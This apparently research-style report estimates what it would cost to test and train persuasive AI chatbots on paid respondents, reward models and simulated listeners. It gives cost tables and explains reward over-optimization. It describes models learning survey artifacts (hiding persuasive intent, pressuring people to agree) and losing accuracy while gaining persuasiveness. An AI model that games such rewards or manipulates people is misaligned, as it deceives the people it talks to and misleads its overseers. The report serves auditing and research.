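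These methods also need a fixed list of options, which suits a choice among finished chatbots or sets of instructions, but a model in training changes with every update. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) treats when to stop testing as a trade-off between the cost of continuing and the benefit to everyone who will later receive the chosen option. A campaign that will use one chatbot with a million voters can justify thousands of test conversations, but a training run may replace each version after 64. Careful testing therefore makes more sense for a few saved versions than for every update.

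## What respondents cost per comparison and per update

Most of the cost of each of those 64 conversations is one respondent's pay for about 15 minutes. The cost of a comparison or a training run is the cost per conversation multiplied by the sample sizes already calculated.

### The price of one conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited through Prolific. According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, researchers choose a reward for each participant and pay a fee on top of it, which is 42.857% of the reward for companies and 33.3% for universities and non-profits. The reward must be at least £6 an hour, and Prolific recommends at least £9.

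The persuasive conversations averaged nine minutes, but Hackenburg and colleagues also asked people for personal details, a short writing sample, answers to the attitude questions (twice), written reasons for their views, and ratings of the conversation. If these other tasks take six minutes, a session lasts 15 minutes. At £9 an hour, the respondent earns £2.25 and a company pays Prolific another 96p.

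Screening adds little to the cost. Prolific requires researchers to pay at least 10p to anyone turned away by a study's own screening questions. If one person in five is turned away, this adds about 4p to each completed session, including the fee. Dropouts cost almost nothing, because Prolific does not charge for people who leave early or run out of time.

The AI sent about seven messages per conversation. If each is 200 words long, and a provider charges £2 per million tokens (fragments of words) read and £8 per million written, a conversation costs about 4p to run. Using a reward model to pick each reply from several candidates raises that cost to about 50p with 12 candidates and 85p with 20, because the system has to write and score all of them.

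The table gives low, middle and high cases for a company. The session lengths, failure rate and token prices are assumptions, and the totals are this report's own calculations.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of session | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Pay per hour | £6 | £9 | £12 |
| Pay per session | £1.20 | £2.25 | £5.00 |
| Prolific's fee | £0.51 | £0.96 | £2.14 |
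| Screening | £0.04 | £0.04 | £0.04 |
| Running the model | £0.04 | £0.04 | £0.85 |
| **Total, rounded** | **£1.80** | **£3.30** | **£8.00** |

The high case allows for longer conversations, like those in the 2026 experiments, and for 20 candidate replies. Its hourly rate is $16, converted to pounds at the rate of $4 to £3 that Prolific's pay rules imply. A university would pay about £3.07 in the middle case because its fee is lower. The table excludes VAT, which applies only to the fee and would add 19p to the middle case at the British rate of 20%.

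Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, paid 35 Prolific workers a similar rate, $16 an hour, to check notes on court cases. Tasks took 11.2 minutes on average, so each cost about £3 with the academic fee (own arithmetic).

Using another panel would not change the cost much. MobLab's *How Study Costs and Service Fees are Calculated* sets a minimum of $8 an hour and recommends at least $10, plus a percentage fee. A 15-minute session at the recommended rate would cost about £2.75 even if the fee were as high as Prolific's corporate fee (own arithmetic).

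#### Why the low price may save nothing

Paying £6 an hour instead of £9 would cut the cost of a 15-minute session by a third, from £3.30 to about £2.20, but the study would draw on a narrower group of people. Prolific cites research by Aksoy and Nevo (2025) in which the lowest wage people would accept was related to their attention span, among other things. In the same research, the practical floor was about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes, slightly above the $12 that Prolific recommends. Prolific takes a percentage of what researchers pay, so it has an interest in this advice, but the concern about low pay is reasonable.

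Less attentive respondents give noisier answers. If low pay raised the residual standard deviation from 15 points to 20, roughly the difference between Prolific and Lucid in Jordan and colleagues' data, a comparison would need 78% more people. At £2.20 per person, the larger sample would cost as much as the original sample at £3.90 per person (own arithmetic), so the developer would pay more than at the recommended rate.

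Pay can also fall below Prolific's minimum of £6 an hour by accident during training. Each respondent gets a fixed reward, but Prolific checks the hourly rate against the median time people take. At £2.25 per session, the rate falls below the minimum once the median passes 22.5 minutes. If training taught a model to prolong conversations, the developer would eventually have to raise the reward.

### What a comparison costs

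The next table shows what a comparison between two equal groups costs at each of the three prices, assuming a pre-measure, a residual standard deviation of 15 and 80% power (own calculations).

| Difference to detect | Respondents in total | At £1.80 | At £3.30 | At £8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70 | £130 | £230 | £560 |
| 3 points | 780 | £1,400 | £2,600 | £6,200 |
| 1 point | 7,000 | £12,600 | £23,100 | £56,000 |
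| 0.5 points | 28,200 | £50,800 | £93,100 | £226,000 |
| 0.4 points | 44,000 | £79,000 | £145,000 | £352,000 |

Checking whether a leading model persuades at all costs very little. Finding the better of two commercial releases takes about 580 people, or £1,900, if they differ by 3.5 points, as the two versions of GPT-4o did. Only small refinements are expensive to test. Showing that personalization adds 0.4 points would cost more than most research groups could justify for one result.

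A developer who only needs to pick the better version 80% of the time, without proving that it is better, would need about 640 people, or £2,100, if the two versions differ by 1 point.

At £3.30 each, the 76,977 participations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments would have cost about £254,000. The actual total may have been lower if the researchers qualified for the academic fee, or higher because sessions in the first experiment usually included a second conversation. Including those second conversations and the control chats, the three experiments produced about 102,000 conversations (own count from the published group sizes).

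A second conversation in the same session is slightly cheaper than the first because respondents don't have to give their age and party again. If the repeated parts take three of the six survey minutes, two conversations in one session cost about 10% less than two separate sessions (own arithmetic). The saving is small because most of what the developer pays for is the time respondents spend talking.

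### What a training run costs

Cheng and colleagues published a training schedule for a reward that closely resembles attitude change. They trained three small open models to act as the prosecution in criminal cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. In each case, the model presented evidence over three rounds to GPT-5-mini, which played the court and was instructed to update its belief by a particular formula. The reward was GPT-5-mini's final belief that the defendant was guilty minus its initial belief.

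The run lasted 100 updates with a batch size of 16 and four attempts at each case. If the batch size counts cases, each update used 64 conversations, and the whole run used 6,400. (If it counts attempts, both numbers are four times smaller.)

In the same paper, a longer schedule of 500 updates with a batch size of 64 trained models to play the court. The reward came from a formula that calculated what the court should believe, so no persuader was involved, but the schedule still shows how long such training can run. It used 32,000 or 128,000 attempts, depending on what the batch size counts.

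Cheng and colleagues paid nobody for these conversations. The table shows what schedules of the same size would cost if each conversation had a paid respondent. The last two rows use the estimate that, because of respondent noise, it takes 57 real conversations to match one noise-free conversation (own arithmetic).

| Schedule | Conversations | At £1.80 | At £3.30 | At £8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One update of 64 | 64 | £115 | £211 | £512 |
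| 100 updates of 64 | 6,400 | £11,500 | £21,100 | £51,200 |
| 500 updates of 64 | 32,000 | £57,600 | £106,000 | £256,000 |
| 500 updates of 256 | 128,000 | £230,000 | £422,000 | £1.0 million |
| One update with the precision of 64 noise-free conversations | 3,650 | £6,600 | £12,000 | £29,200 |
| 500 such updates | 1.8 million | £3.3 million | £6.0 million | £14.6 million |

At £3.30, the same 500 updates cost £106,000 if they use as many conversations as a published run, but each reward is then far noisier. Matching that run's precision raises the cost to £6 million. Neither figure shows how much a given gain in persuasion would cost.

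The short run worked well with a simulated court. On average, the untrained models raised the court's belief in the defendant's guilt by 0.29 to 0.36, and the versions trained on a mixture of formulas raised it by 0.44 to 0.46. The court started at 0.5, so the trained models came close to the largest possible increase, which was also 0.5.

Spending £21,100 on people would probably not produce the same result. The published confidence intervals imply that the untrained models' rewards had a standard deviation of 8 or 9 points on a 0–100 scale, including real differences between the cases. With people, the noise alone has a standard deviation of about 15 points (own arithmetic). The simulated court also left much more room for improvement in practice. Training added 10 to 17 points there, while Hackenburg and colleagues found a difference of only 3.5 points between two commercial releases.

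A developer's costs therefore depend on whether the possible gains come from a few large improvements or many small ones. In the earlier example, 640 conversations were enough to gain about 3 points from ten large features, and would cost £2,100. Judging 100 small features equally well would take 64,000 conversations and cost £211,000. Real training would be less efficient than either calculation, but a forecaster should not treat £6 million as the minimum cost. A developer could plausibly gain the first few points for tens of thousands of pounds, with each further point costing much more.

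### What more money cannot speed up

A batch of 64 respondents takes at least as long as the slowest of them, plus the time it takes to fill the places.

If each batch takes half an hour, 500 updates take 250 hours, or about three weeks of recruiting for 12 hours a day (own arithmetic). The developer also has to keep the model available for those 250 hours. Renting 16 processors at an assumed £2 an hour each would add £8,000 to a £106,000 run. Starting the next batch before the last one finishes would save time, but some of the rewards would apply to a slightly outdated version of the model.

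Large batches are much harder to recruit. Over their five months of data collection, Hackenburg and colleagues averaged about 480 participations a day. That average includes any days between experiments, so Prolific could certainly supply people faster. At that rate, though, a batch of 3,650 would take more than a week, and 500 such batches would take over ten years. Even at ten times the rate, the run would last about a year (own arithmetic), and by then the developer would probably want to start again from a newer model.

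#### Running out of people

A run of 32,000 conversations could use a new respondent for each conversation, since Hackenburg and colleagues reached 42,357 British adults in about five months. A run of 1.8 million could not, because it would require 43 conversations from each of those adults, or about 11 hours per person (own arithmetic). Recruiting in other countries would help, but the developer would then train on a mixture of political cultures, and an argument about the National Health Service that persuades people in Britain may not persuade people in Ohio.

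Repeat participants also differ from first-time respondents. At the end of a session, Hackenburg and colleagues showed each person her first and last answers and asked her to explain why they differed or had stayed the same. Someone who has seen that page several times knows that her answers will be compared. She might stick more firmly to her first answer, or change it in the way she thinks the researchers want. Participants took part fewer than two times on average, so these experiments provide little evidence about how someone behaves in her twentieth conversation.

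A developer who targets a narrower group will run out of respondents sooner. Prolific doesn't charge extra for representative samples or for its existing filters, such as age or country. It is unlikely to have a filter for opponents of one particular policy, so the developer would have to ask people whether they oppose it. If half of those asked are opponents, paying the others 10p each adds about 14p to each conversation. If one in ten is an opponent, it adds £1.29 (own arithmetic). In that case, finding enough opponents is a bigger problem than paying the rest, and Prolific warns that hard-to-reach groups usually expect higher rewards.

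### Who could afford it

Almost any organisation could afford a single comparison. The campaigns in Hewitt and colleagues' archive surveyed about 3,400 people per experiment to choose between ads. The same number of chatbot conversations would cost about £11,300 (own arithmetic). An ad test should cost less because it takes less of each person's time. Campaigns that already test ads on this scale could easily test chatbots too.

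Training at the published scale, for £21,100 or £106,000, would be a large but possible expense for a local campaign or a university group. At the 2024 general election, British law allowed a party contesting every seat in Great Britain to spend about £34 million. The £106,000 run would have used 0.3% of that limit, and the £6 million run about 18%, which is far too much for an experimental chatbot.

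A leading AI developer could afford either price. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. At the exchange rate used here, £6 million is about 8% of $100 million.

The price mainly stops small organisations from running long, precise training, and they have a cheaper option, which is to compare existing models. Spending £1,900 to find out which commercial model is 3.5 points more persuasive is much better value than spending £21,100 on a training run with an uncertain result. Small groups are therefore likely to choose among existing models and instructions long before they train on live respondents.

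Time and the supply of people limit everyone who depends on a paid panel more than money does, including wealthy developers and governments. These limits matter much less to a company with its own chatbot users. Suppose a service has a million daily users, and one in a hundred agrees to rate a policy before and after discussing it. The company would collect 10,000 rewards a day and reach 1.8 million in about six months, without paying anyone for their time (own arithmetic with invented figures). The least certain assumption is that one in a hundred would agree, since Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would willingly hold long political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

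Research ethics rules also restrain some actors more than others. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained approval from committees at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and from a board at AISI. A private company or a foreign influence operation may not need anyone's approval.

An auditor can use the low price per respondent to estimate the most conversations a paid-panel budget could have bought. A developer who spent £5,000 on respondents at £1.80 each got at most about 2,800 conversations, or 43 batches of 64. If that developer claims 500 updates of 64 live conversations each, the other 29,000 or so conversations must have come from somewhere else.

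## Reward models and simulated respondents as cheaper substitutes

The other 29,000 conversations need not have involved new respondents. A developer can survey people once, train a model to predict how they would answer, and use its predictions as the remaining rewards. Or the developer can use language models in place of respondents from the start. Both substitutes cost far less per reward than a paid respondent, but they only approximate what people would have answered.

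### Reusing a fixed set of answers

Imagine that 50,000 people each talk with an AI and answer the same questions before and after. We can learn almost nothing about a conversation from one person's recorded change, because about 98% of the variance comes from the respondent. But a reward model trained on all 50,000 conversations can learn patterns across them. For example, if conversations that mention hospital waiting times tend to end 1 point higher than similar ones that don't, the model can use that difference to score a reply that no respondent has seen.

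Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o as their reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations from their first experiment. They cut each conversation into openings of increasing length so the model could learn to score replies mid-conversation.

With 56,283 conversations, an analyst could reliably detect a benefit as small as about 0.35 points from a feature of style that half of them share (own arithmetic, σ = 15). The number of persuasive conversations may have been lower. The published group sizes for the first experiment add up to about 49,000, so the 56,283 probably include some of the control group's chats about dogs and office work.

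Most people in that experiment had two conversations in one session, so the data came from roughly 28,000 sessions. At the middle price from the previous section, with the small saving for a second conversation, these sessions would cost about £166,000 (own arithmetic). That is more than the £106,000 for 500 live updates of 64 conversations each, so a reward model has a high upfront cost.

The saving comes from reusing the reward model. In the two later experiments, it scored 12 or 20 candidates for every reply in about 21,000 conversations, roughly 2.3 million candidates in total. Paying one respondent per candidate to react would have cost about £7.6 million (own arithmetic).

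Hackenburg and colleagues published their code and summary data but kept the conversations private to protect participants. Other developers who want a similar reward model therefore have to pay for a new survey or already have suitable records.

### What the reward model added

In these experiments, the reward model only chose between replies and did not change any model's weights. The table gives each model's persuasion effect in scale points, with the gains calculated from the published effects.

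| Model | Experiment | Without the reward model | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | Second | 5.93 | 8.97 | 3.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open) | Second | 7.64 | 9.76 | 2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Second | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Second | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | Second | 11.44 | 11.50 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Third | 8.62 | 8.89 | 0.27 |
| Grok-3 | Third | 9.05 | 9.66 | 0.61 |
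| GPT-4.5 | Third | 10.51 | 11.78 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Third | 11.76 | 12.74 | 0.98 |

The open models gained 2.32 points on average. The commercial models' average gain was −0.08 in the second experiment and 0.80 in the third, or 0.63 with the two combined (95% interval 0.21 to 1.05). A fixed set of human answers can therefore improve persuasion without a new respondent for each choice, although the gain for the best models is small.

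The most striking result is the gain for the smallest Llama model, which can run on a laptop but became as persuasive as GPT-4o's August 2024 release. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could use such methods to build highly persuasive systems and get around the safeguards on the largest models. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained through OpenAI's service. Anyone who copied the set-up would depend on OpenAI for every reply. An open reward model might work as well, but the researchers did not test one.

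It is less clear why commercial models gained so little. The researchers suggest that these models' replies are more alike, which would leave the reward model less to choose from. Alternatively, the reward model, a version of GPT-4o, may be unable to identify the more persuasive of a better model's replies. In that case the most persuasive models should gain least, but in the third experiment they gained most. However, the gains have standard errors of about 0.4 points for the OpenAI models and 0.7 for Grok-3 (own arithmetic), so their order could easily be due to chance.

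Having more candidates to choose from explains little of the difference between the two experiments. If candidates' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 averages 1.63 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 20 averages 1.87, so going from 12 to 20 should increase the gain by only about 15% (own arithmetic).

Hackenburg and colleagues regard their result as a likely lower bound, because the reward model chose only between replies written under the same instructions. If the AI was randomly assigned to tell stories, the reward model could pick the best story but could not switch to facts and evidence. A reward model that chose among replies written under different instructions would probably do better, but a developer can get much of that extra gain by using the best instructions from the start.

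The result could also be too optimistic, because the reward model had already been trained on conversations about every issue in the test, held a few months earlier with people from the same British panel. The later experiments reused the 697 issue statements from the second round of the first experiment, which had about 37 persuasive conversations per statement. The model might do worse on a new issue, or on an old one after the news has changed.

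### Copying the conversations that seemed to work

Hackenburg and colleagues' simpler way of reusing the data was to train models to imitate the quarter of conversations that had ended furthest above the prediction. They excluded conversations by six weak models and had about 9,300 training examples.

The open models that imitated them became an estimated 0.26 points more persuasive on average (95% interval −0.17 to 0.69, p = 0.23), so there may have been no gain.

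Selecting conversations on noisy scores would by itself produce a gain about this small. If the true spread between conversations (τ) were 2 points and respondent noise (σ) were 15, the top-scoring quarter of conversations would measure about 19 points better than average but actually be about 0.3 points better (own illustration).

The rest of the apparent advantage comes from the respondents. Some were easier to persuade than their earlier answers suggested, and others happened to move the slider further the second time. In the same illustration, a conversation that is truly 2 points better than average has a 29% chance of reaching the top quarter, and one that is 2 points worse has a 21% chance. Selecting the top quarter therefore selects mostly for persuadable or erratic people and only slightly for good conversations.

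The close match between 0.3 and 0.26 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measured result also fits other values of τ. The expected gain would be 0.1 points with a τ of 1 and about 0.5 points with a τ of 2.5.

Noisy selection may not be the whole explanation either. About three quarters of the eligible conversations came from GPT-4o, which was more persuasive than either Llama model. If the Llama models had learned to match GPT-4o's average, they would have gained about 1.5 points even from randomly selected examples (own arithmetic). Something must also have limited what they learned about persuasion. The small model may have been unable to argue as well, and a reply that suited one person may be a poor example for conversations with others.

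The models picked up some of the habits in the training examples, but those habits did little to make them more persuasive. After training, the models made 0.42 more checkable claims per conversation, and the share of claims rated accurate rose by 4.9 percentage points.

The reward model may have done better partly because it also learned from unsuccessful conversations. If a phrase appears equally often in successful and unsuccessful conversations, a reward model can learn that it makes no difference, whereas a model trained only on the successful quarter may copy it anyway.

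### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

The reward model did not score whether a reply was true. For the open models, it reduced the share of claims rated accurate by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 3.1). The estimated reductions for commercial models were 1.2 and 0.3 percentage points, and neither was statistically significant.

Hackenburg and colleagues got these figures by having a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim from 0 to 100, and counting claims rated above 50 as accurate. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. This agreement is good enough to compare groups of thousands of conversations, but not to settle whether a particular claim is true.

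The loss is small compared with other differences in the same data. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 release, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. With the facts-and-evidence instructions, 62% of the newer release's claims were accurate, versus 78% with other instructions.

False claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told the large Llama model to make things up, accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points but persuasion did not increase. More likely, the reward model favoured replies with more claims, and the extra claims were less reliable. With the reward model, open models made 1.15 more claims per conversation.

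Even so, the number of claims can account for only part of the gain. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, 1.15 extra claims would add about 0.35 points, or 15% of the 2.32-point gain (own arithmetic). The reward model must also have scored replies on something else, such as which claims they used or how well they answered the respondent. Nobody specified these criteria, so a developer may not know what the reward model scores highly until someone checks the conversations.

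### Replacing the respondents altogether

A developer with no human data can have one language model try to persuade another. If the simulated respondent costs as much to run as the persuader, a conversation costs about 8p instead of £3.30, so the 1.8 million conversations in the most precise training run would cost about £146,000 instead of £6 million (own arithmetic).

Simulated respondents are cheaper, and a developer can also restart one as often as necessary. The developer can then test four versions of an argument on exactly the same listener, so differences between listeners no longer obscure differences between the arguments.

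*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* trained a small Llama model with 3 billion weights to persuade a simulated listener. The listener, another Llama model, chose one of seven positions on a claim. The reward was how far the listener moved from its starting position toward the persuader's side. Training significantly increased the persuader's success, including with other listener models.

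The study's 45 participants from Prolific read transcripts and judged whether the simulated listener had changed its position in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. None of them was a target of persuasion. Their approval shows that the behaviour looked plausible, which is a much easier test than predicting how a person would have reacted. The paper cites earlier research by Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a model's ratings of persuasiveness did not correlate well with human judgements.

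#### Asking the simulated respondent after every turn

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) also put three yes/no questions to a copy of the conversation after each turn, which is impossible with a human respondent. The questions asked whether the persuader understood the listener's worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether the listener was becoming more open to the proposal. They then discarded the copy, so the questions did not affect the conversation.

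The score was the listener model's probability of answering "yes" minus its probability of answering "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.3, the score is 0.3. If the persuader's next reply raises the score to 0.7, the persuader receives a reward of 0.2, half the increase. The persuader also received a reward at the end, which was highest if the listener fully accepted the proposal, and a reward for its strategy, which a separate language model scored.

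The scenarios came from areas such as healthcare, financial advice and personal relationships, and each listener had a hidden reason to resist. The trained model won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios. An otherwise identical model trained without the belief questions reached 35.8%, and the best untrained commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 25.8%. Most of the improvement came from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a decision. The share of outright rejections was similar for all systems.

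The version that scored 52.5% had trained on 3,840 conversations (60 updates of 64 each). The same number of conversations with humans would cost about £12,700 (own arithmetic), but the rewards would be far noisier and there would be no copy of each participant to question.

Liu and colleagues tested no human listeners and say it remains an open question whether their results would transfer to people. The results depended heavily on which model played the listener. On a set of 60 scenarios, the same trained persuader won full acceptance from 75% of listeners played by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but only 45% of those played by Claude Haiku 4.5. Without human data, using either figure to predict the effect on people would be guesswork.

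### What it means to score 81 for human likeness

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* compared simulated respondents with real ones. The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific to talk with GPT-5 and asked many of them for their opinion on a 0–100 scale after every message. Roughly half barely changed their opinion, while the rest changed it a lot early in the conversation and then partly reverted.

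The researchers then tested three kinds of simulated respondent. The first was an ordinary language model asked to play the part, and the second was also given a description of how the relevant beliefs were connected. The third was a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs with a probability attached to each. A message that made one belief more likely also shifted the beliefs connected to it. For example, raising the probability that short videos reduce attention spans would also raise the probability that social media makes people stupid. A language model turned the result into a written reply.

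A separate language model read each conversation, along with the opinions after each turn, and rated from 0 to 100 how human the respondent seemed. Real people scored 80 on average, the Bayesian network 81, and the two ordinary simulations 65 and 64.

A score of 81 means that one language model rated the simulated conversations about as convincing as the real ones, which scored 80, based on 50 conversations of each kind. It does not mean that the simulation predicts 81% of people's reactions or is more human than a person. The score of 80 for real people shows that the rating model marks down genuine human behaviour too. How closely a simulation matches the beliefs of particular people is a separate question, which the paper calls replay error.

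The low scores are still a reason for caution, because most earlier work used ordinary simulations. Those simulations were also too easy to persuade. A naive persuader moved the ordinary simulation 7.6 points in its favour on a 100-point scale, but moved the Bayesian network 6.9 points the other way. The choice of simulation also changed which leading AI model appeared most persuasive, so a developer who relied on the wrong simulation could select the wrong model before training began.

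### Why the errors grow

Adding respondents helps average out random errors, but scoring the same argument 100 times with a reward model repeats the same error. Training then increases whatever the reward model scores too highly, because the reward does not separate that error from real persuasion.

Some of these errors come from chance in the original survey. Suppose that 100 features of an AI's style have no effect on people, and that each appears at random in half of the 56,283 conversations. Some will look helpful and others harmful by chance, typically by about 0.1 points. An AI that adopts every feature that looks helpful and drops every one that looks harmful would appear to gain about 5 points without becoming more persuasive (own arithmetic, σ = 15). Reward models usually learn more cautious estimates, which would reduce the false gain but not remove it.

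Larger errors can arise when training produces conversations unlike any in the data. Suppose a reward model has learned that each extra claim adds 0.30 points, however many there are, but people actually gain 0.30 points per claim only for the first 20 extra claims. After that they lose patience, and each further claim lowers the total by 0.10 points. The table shows the consequences. The example is invented, apart from the 0.30.

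| Extra claims | Predicted gain | Real gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 20 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 40 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 60 | 18 | 2 | 16 |

The reward model is accurate for the kinds of conversation it was trained on. But the training procedure keeps adding claims because the predicted gain keeps rising after the real gain has started to fall, a problem researchers call over-optimization.

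Choosing the best of 12 replies carries less risk than training the AI on the reward model's scores, since the AI might have written any of those replies anyway. The 2.32-point gain among real people shows that the reward model was still useful under that much optimization. Hundreds of weight updates would move the AI's replies much further from the original conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test that.

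The experiments by Liu and colleagues include a small example of the problem, a model trained with twice as much weight on the belief questions. Its listeners answered those questions just as favourably, but its best version won full acceptance in only 30% of scenarios instead of 52.5%. The answers barely distinguished listeners who were ready to commit from those who still had a condition, so the persuader had less reason to settle the last concern. There was only one training run at each weight, so some of the difference could be luck. Still, the reward diverged from the goal even though the same simulated listener supplied both.

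Training against several kinds of simulated respondent may help, because a trick that works on one may fail on another. Cheng and colleagues compared persuaders trained only against a listener who weighs evidence by the rules of probability with persuaders trained against a mixture of listeners, including some who cling to their earlier beliefs. If the evidence justifies moving from 50% to 80%, a listener who gives 30% weight to the old belief moves only to 71%.

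Training with a mixture of simulated listeners improved the average change in belief by 2.5% to 12%, even when the persuaders later faced GPT-5-mini. The gain was modest, and the listeners were again language models. If they all share a weakness that people don't have, using a mixture won't correct for it.

### How many people it takes to notice

A developer can check a substitute by testing the old and new versions of the AI on fresh respondents and comparing the measured gain with the predicted one. The prediction is a fixed number, so all the sampling error comes from the two groups of people. Detecting a shortfall from the predicted gain therefore requires the same sample as detecting a difference of that size between two versions. The table assumes a predicted gain of 5 points, a standard deviation of 15, 80% power and £3.30 per conversation (own arithmetic).

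| Real gain | Shortfall | Respondents in total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 points | 280 | £920 |
| 2 | 3 points | 780 | £2,600 |
| 4 | 1 point | 7,000 | £23,100 |

Small errors are expensive to detect, unlike complete failures, but it is best to find them before further training makes them worse.

One check at the end may come too late, but checking more often makes a false alarm more likely. A developer who checks ten times during a run at the usual 5% threshold has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the reward model is perfect. Reducing that chance to about 5% requires a stricter threshold, which raises the sample needed to detect a 3-point shortfall from 780 people to about 1,330 per check. Ten checks would then cost about £43,900 (own arithmetic). That is less than half the price of 500 live updates of 64 conversations, but it is in addition to the cost of the original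 survey.

The new conversations can also help repair the reward model, because they show how people respond to the kinds of replies that training has produced. But once the developer has used these conversations for training, they no longer provide an independent test, so the next check needs new people.

When a reward model predicts a gain, an auditor should ask when people last confirmed the gain and for which version of the AI. A large original survey is not enough, because even 56,283 conversations could include none with the version on sale.

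These checks measure only attitudes, so they would miss a loss of accuracy like the one in the open models. Such a loss is much cheaper to detect because it depends on what the AI writes. About 5,100 conversations would be enough to detect a drop of 2.2 percentage points, judging by the published standard error. Generating those conversations with simulated respondents at 8p each would cost about £410, plus the cost of checking the claims (own arithmetic). Simulated respondents are better suited to this than to measuring persuasion, provided they prompt the AI to make the same kinds of claims as people do.

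## Survey artifacts that a reward would pay for

A test on new respondents can fail to detect that an AI has learned to change people's answers without changing their views. The new respondents answer the same questions as the old ones, so the AI will score just as well with them.

Survey artifacts bias the reward, and collecting more data doesn't remove bias. Going from 64 conversations to 6,400 cuts the standard error of the average reward from 1.9 points to 0.19 (own arithmetic, σ = 15), but an artifact that adds 1 point to every answer still raises the average by 1 point.

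Survey artifacts harm training mainly when they depend on what the AI writes, because an artifact of constant size cancels when a developer compares one conversation with another. Suppose one stylistic habit adds 0.5 points to the measured attitude change by changing people's minds, and another adds 1.5 points by making disagreement feel rude (invented figures). The second habit earns three times the reward, so training strengthens it sooner, and extra data makes this more certain.

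### Answering as the researcher seems to want

Respondents who guess the purpose of a study may adjust their answers to help it along, which researchers call a demand effect. The usual control group doesn't remove this effect from a persuasion study, because someone who has read seven messages in favour of net zero can guess which way the researchers expect her views to move, while someone who has chatted about dogs can't. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, and told participants the purpose only at the end, but a one-sided conversation between two identical sets of questions is still a strong hint.

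Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested how much such hints matter. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random share of them what the researchers expected to find. The treatment effects stayed the same. Even paying people to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently produce those answers.

*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) tested how much people change their choices to suit researchers, using 11 standard economics tasks such as dividing money with a stranger. Some participants read that the researchers expected higher choices than usual, and others read that they expected lower ones. The two groups' choices differed by about 0.13 standard deviations. When the researchers instead said that choosing higher or lower would do them a favour,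 the difference grew to about 0.6 standard deviations.

On an attitude scale with a standard deviation of 25, those gaps would be about 3 and 15 points. If the effect is equally strong in both directions, a hint moves answers by about 1.6 points and a request for a favour by about 7.5 (own arithmetic). These figures are rough, because people may guard their political views more closely than their choices in a game. A shift of 1.6 points is small compared with a persuasion effect of 10, but it is larger than many of the differences between versions that an optimizer has to detect.

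Both studies are rightly reassuring about ordinary surveys, but less so about training, because they used hints that were written in advance and worded the same for everyone. Training on attitude change would try thousands of hints and keep those that moved answers most, which neither study did. The favour wording shows how much the size of the effect can depend on a single sentence.

Guessing the purpose can also push answers the other way. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain to judge a hypothetical campaign contact on an issue they cared about. People found openly persuasive contact less acceptable than informational contact and more threatening to their freedom of opinion. They also judged AI chatbots more harshly than human campaigners. Respondents only imagined the contact,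 so the experiment doesn't show how their attitudes would have moved. But if some people resist when they notice an attempt to persuade them, hiding the attempt also raises the reward.

To help measure the artifact, a study could include a version of the AI that says which side it favours, gives no arguments, and then chats pleasantly about the topic for nine minutes. Any measured attitude change beyond the ordinary control group's would mostly reflect people adjusting their answers to match the AI's stated view, although some may sincerely defer to its opinion.

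A developer could also follow de Quidt and colleagues by telling some respondents that the researchers expect more agreement and others that the researchers expect less. If the gap in agreement between those groups is wider for a trained model than for the original, the trained model makes people more responsive to what they think the researchers expect. Detecting a 3-point increase in the gap takes about 3,100 respondents across four groups, which costs roughly £10,300 at £3.30 each (own arithmetic, σ = 15).

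### Politeness towards the AI

People may also agree because the conversation was pleasant and disagreeing afterwards would feel ungracious. This differs from a demand effect because the respondent wants to please her conversation partner, and may not know or care what the researchers hope to find.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that politeness was not the main cause of the effects they measured. One of their eight sets of instructions, based on a method called deep canvassing, told the model to ask about the person's views, reflect them back and make the person feel understood before offering any arguments. These instructions should have done well if people were mostly being polite, but they did significantly worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. The test is imperfect because a model that spends its first messages listening has less time to argue.

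The follow-up survey gives a rough upper limit on how much of the measured change was politeness to the chatbot. A month after a GPT-4o conversation, 3.2 of the original 8.8 points remained, and politeness is unlikely to last that long. If so, it could explain at most the 5.6 points that disappeared (own arithmetic), and probably explains much less, because people also forget arguments.

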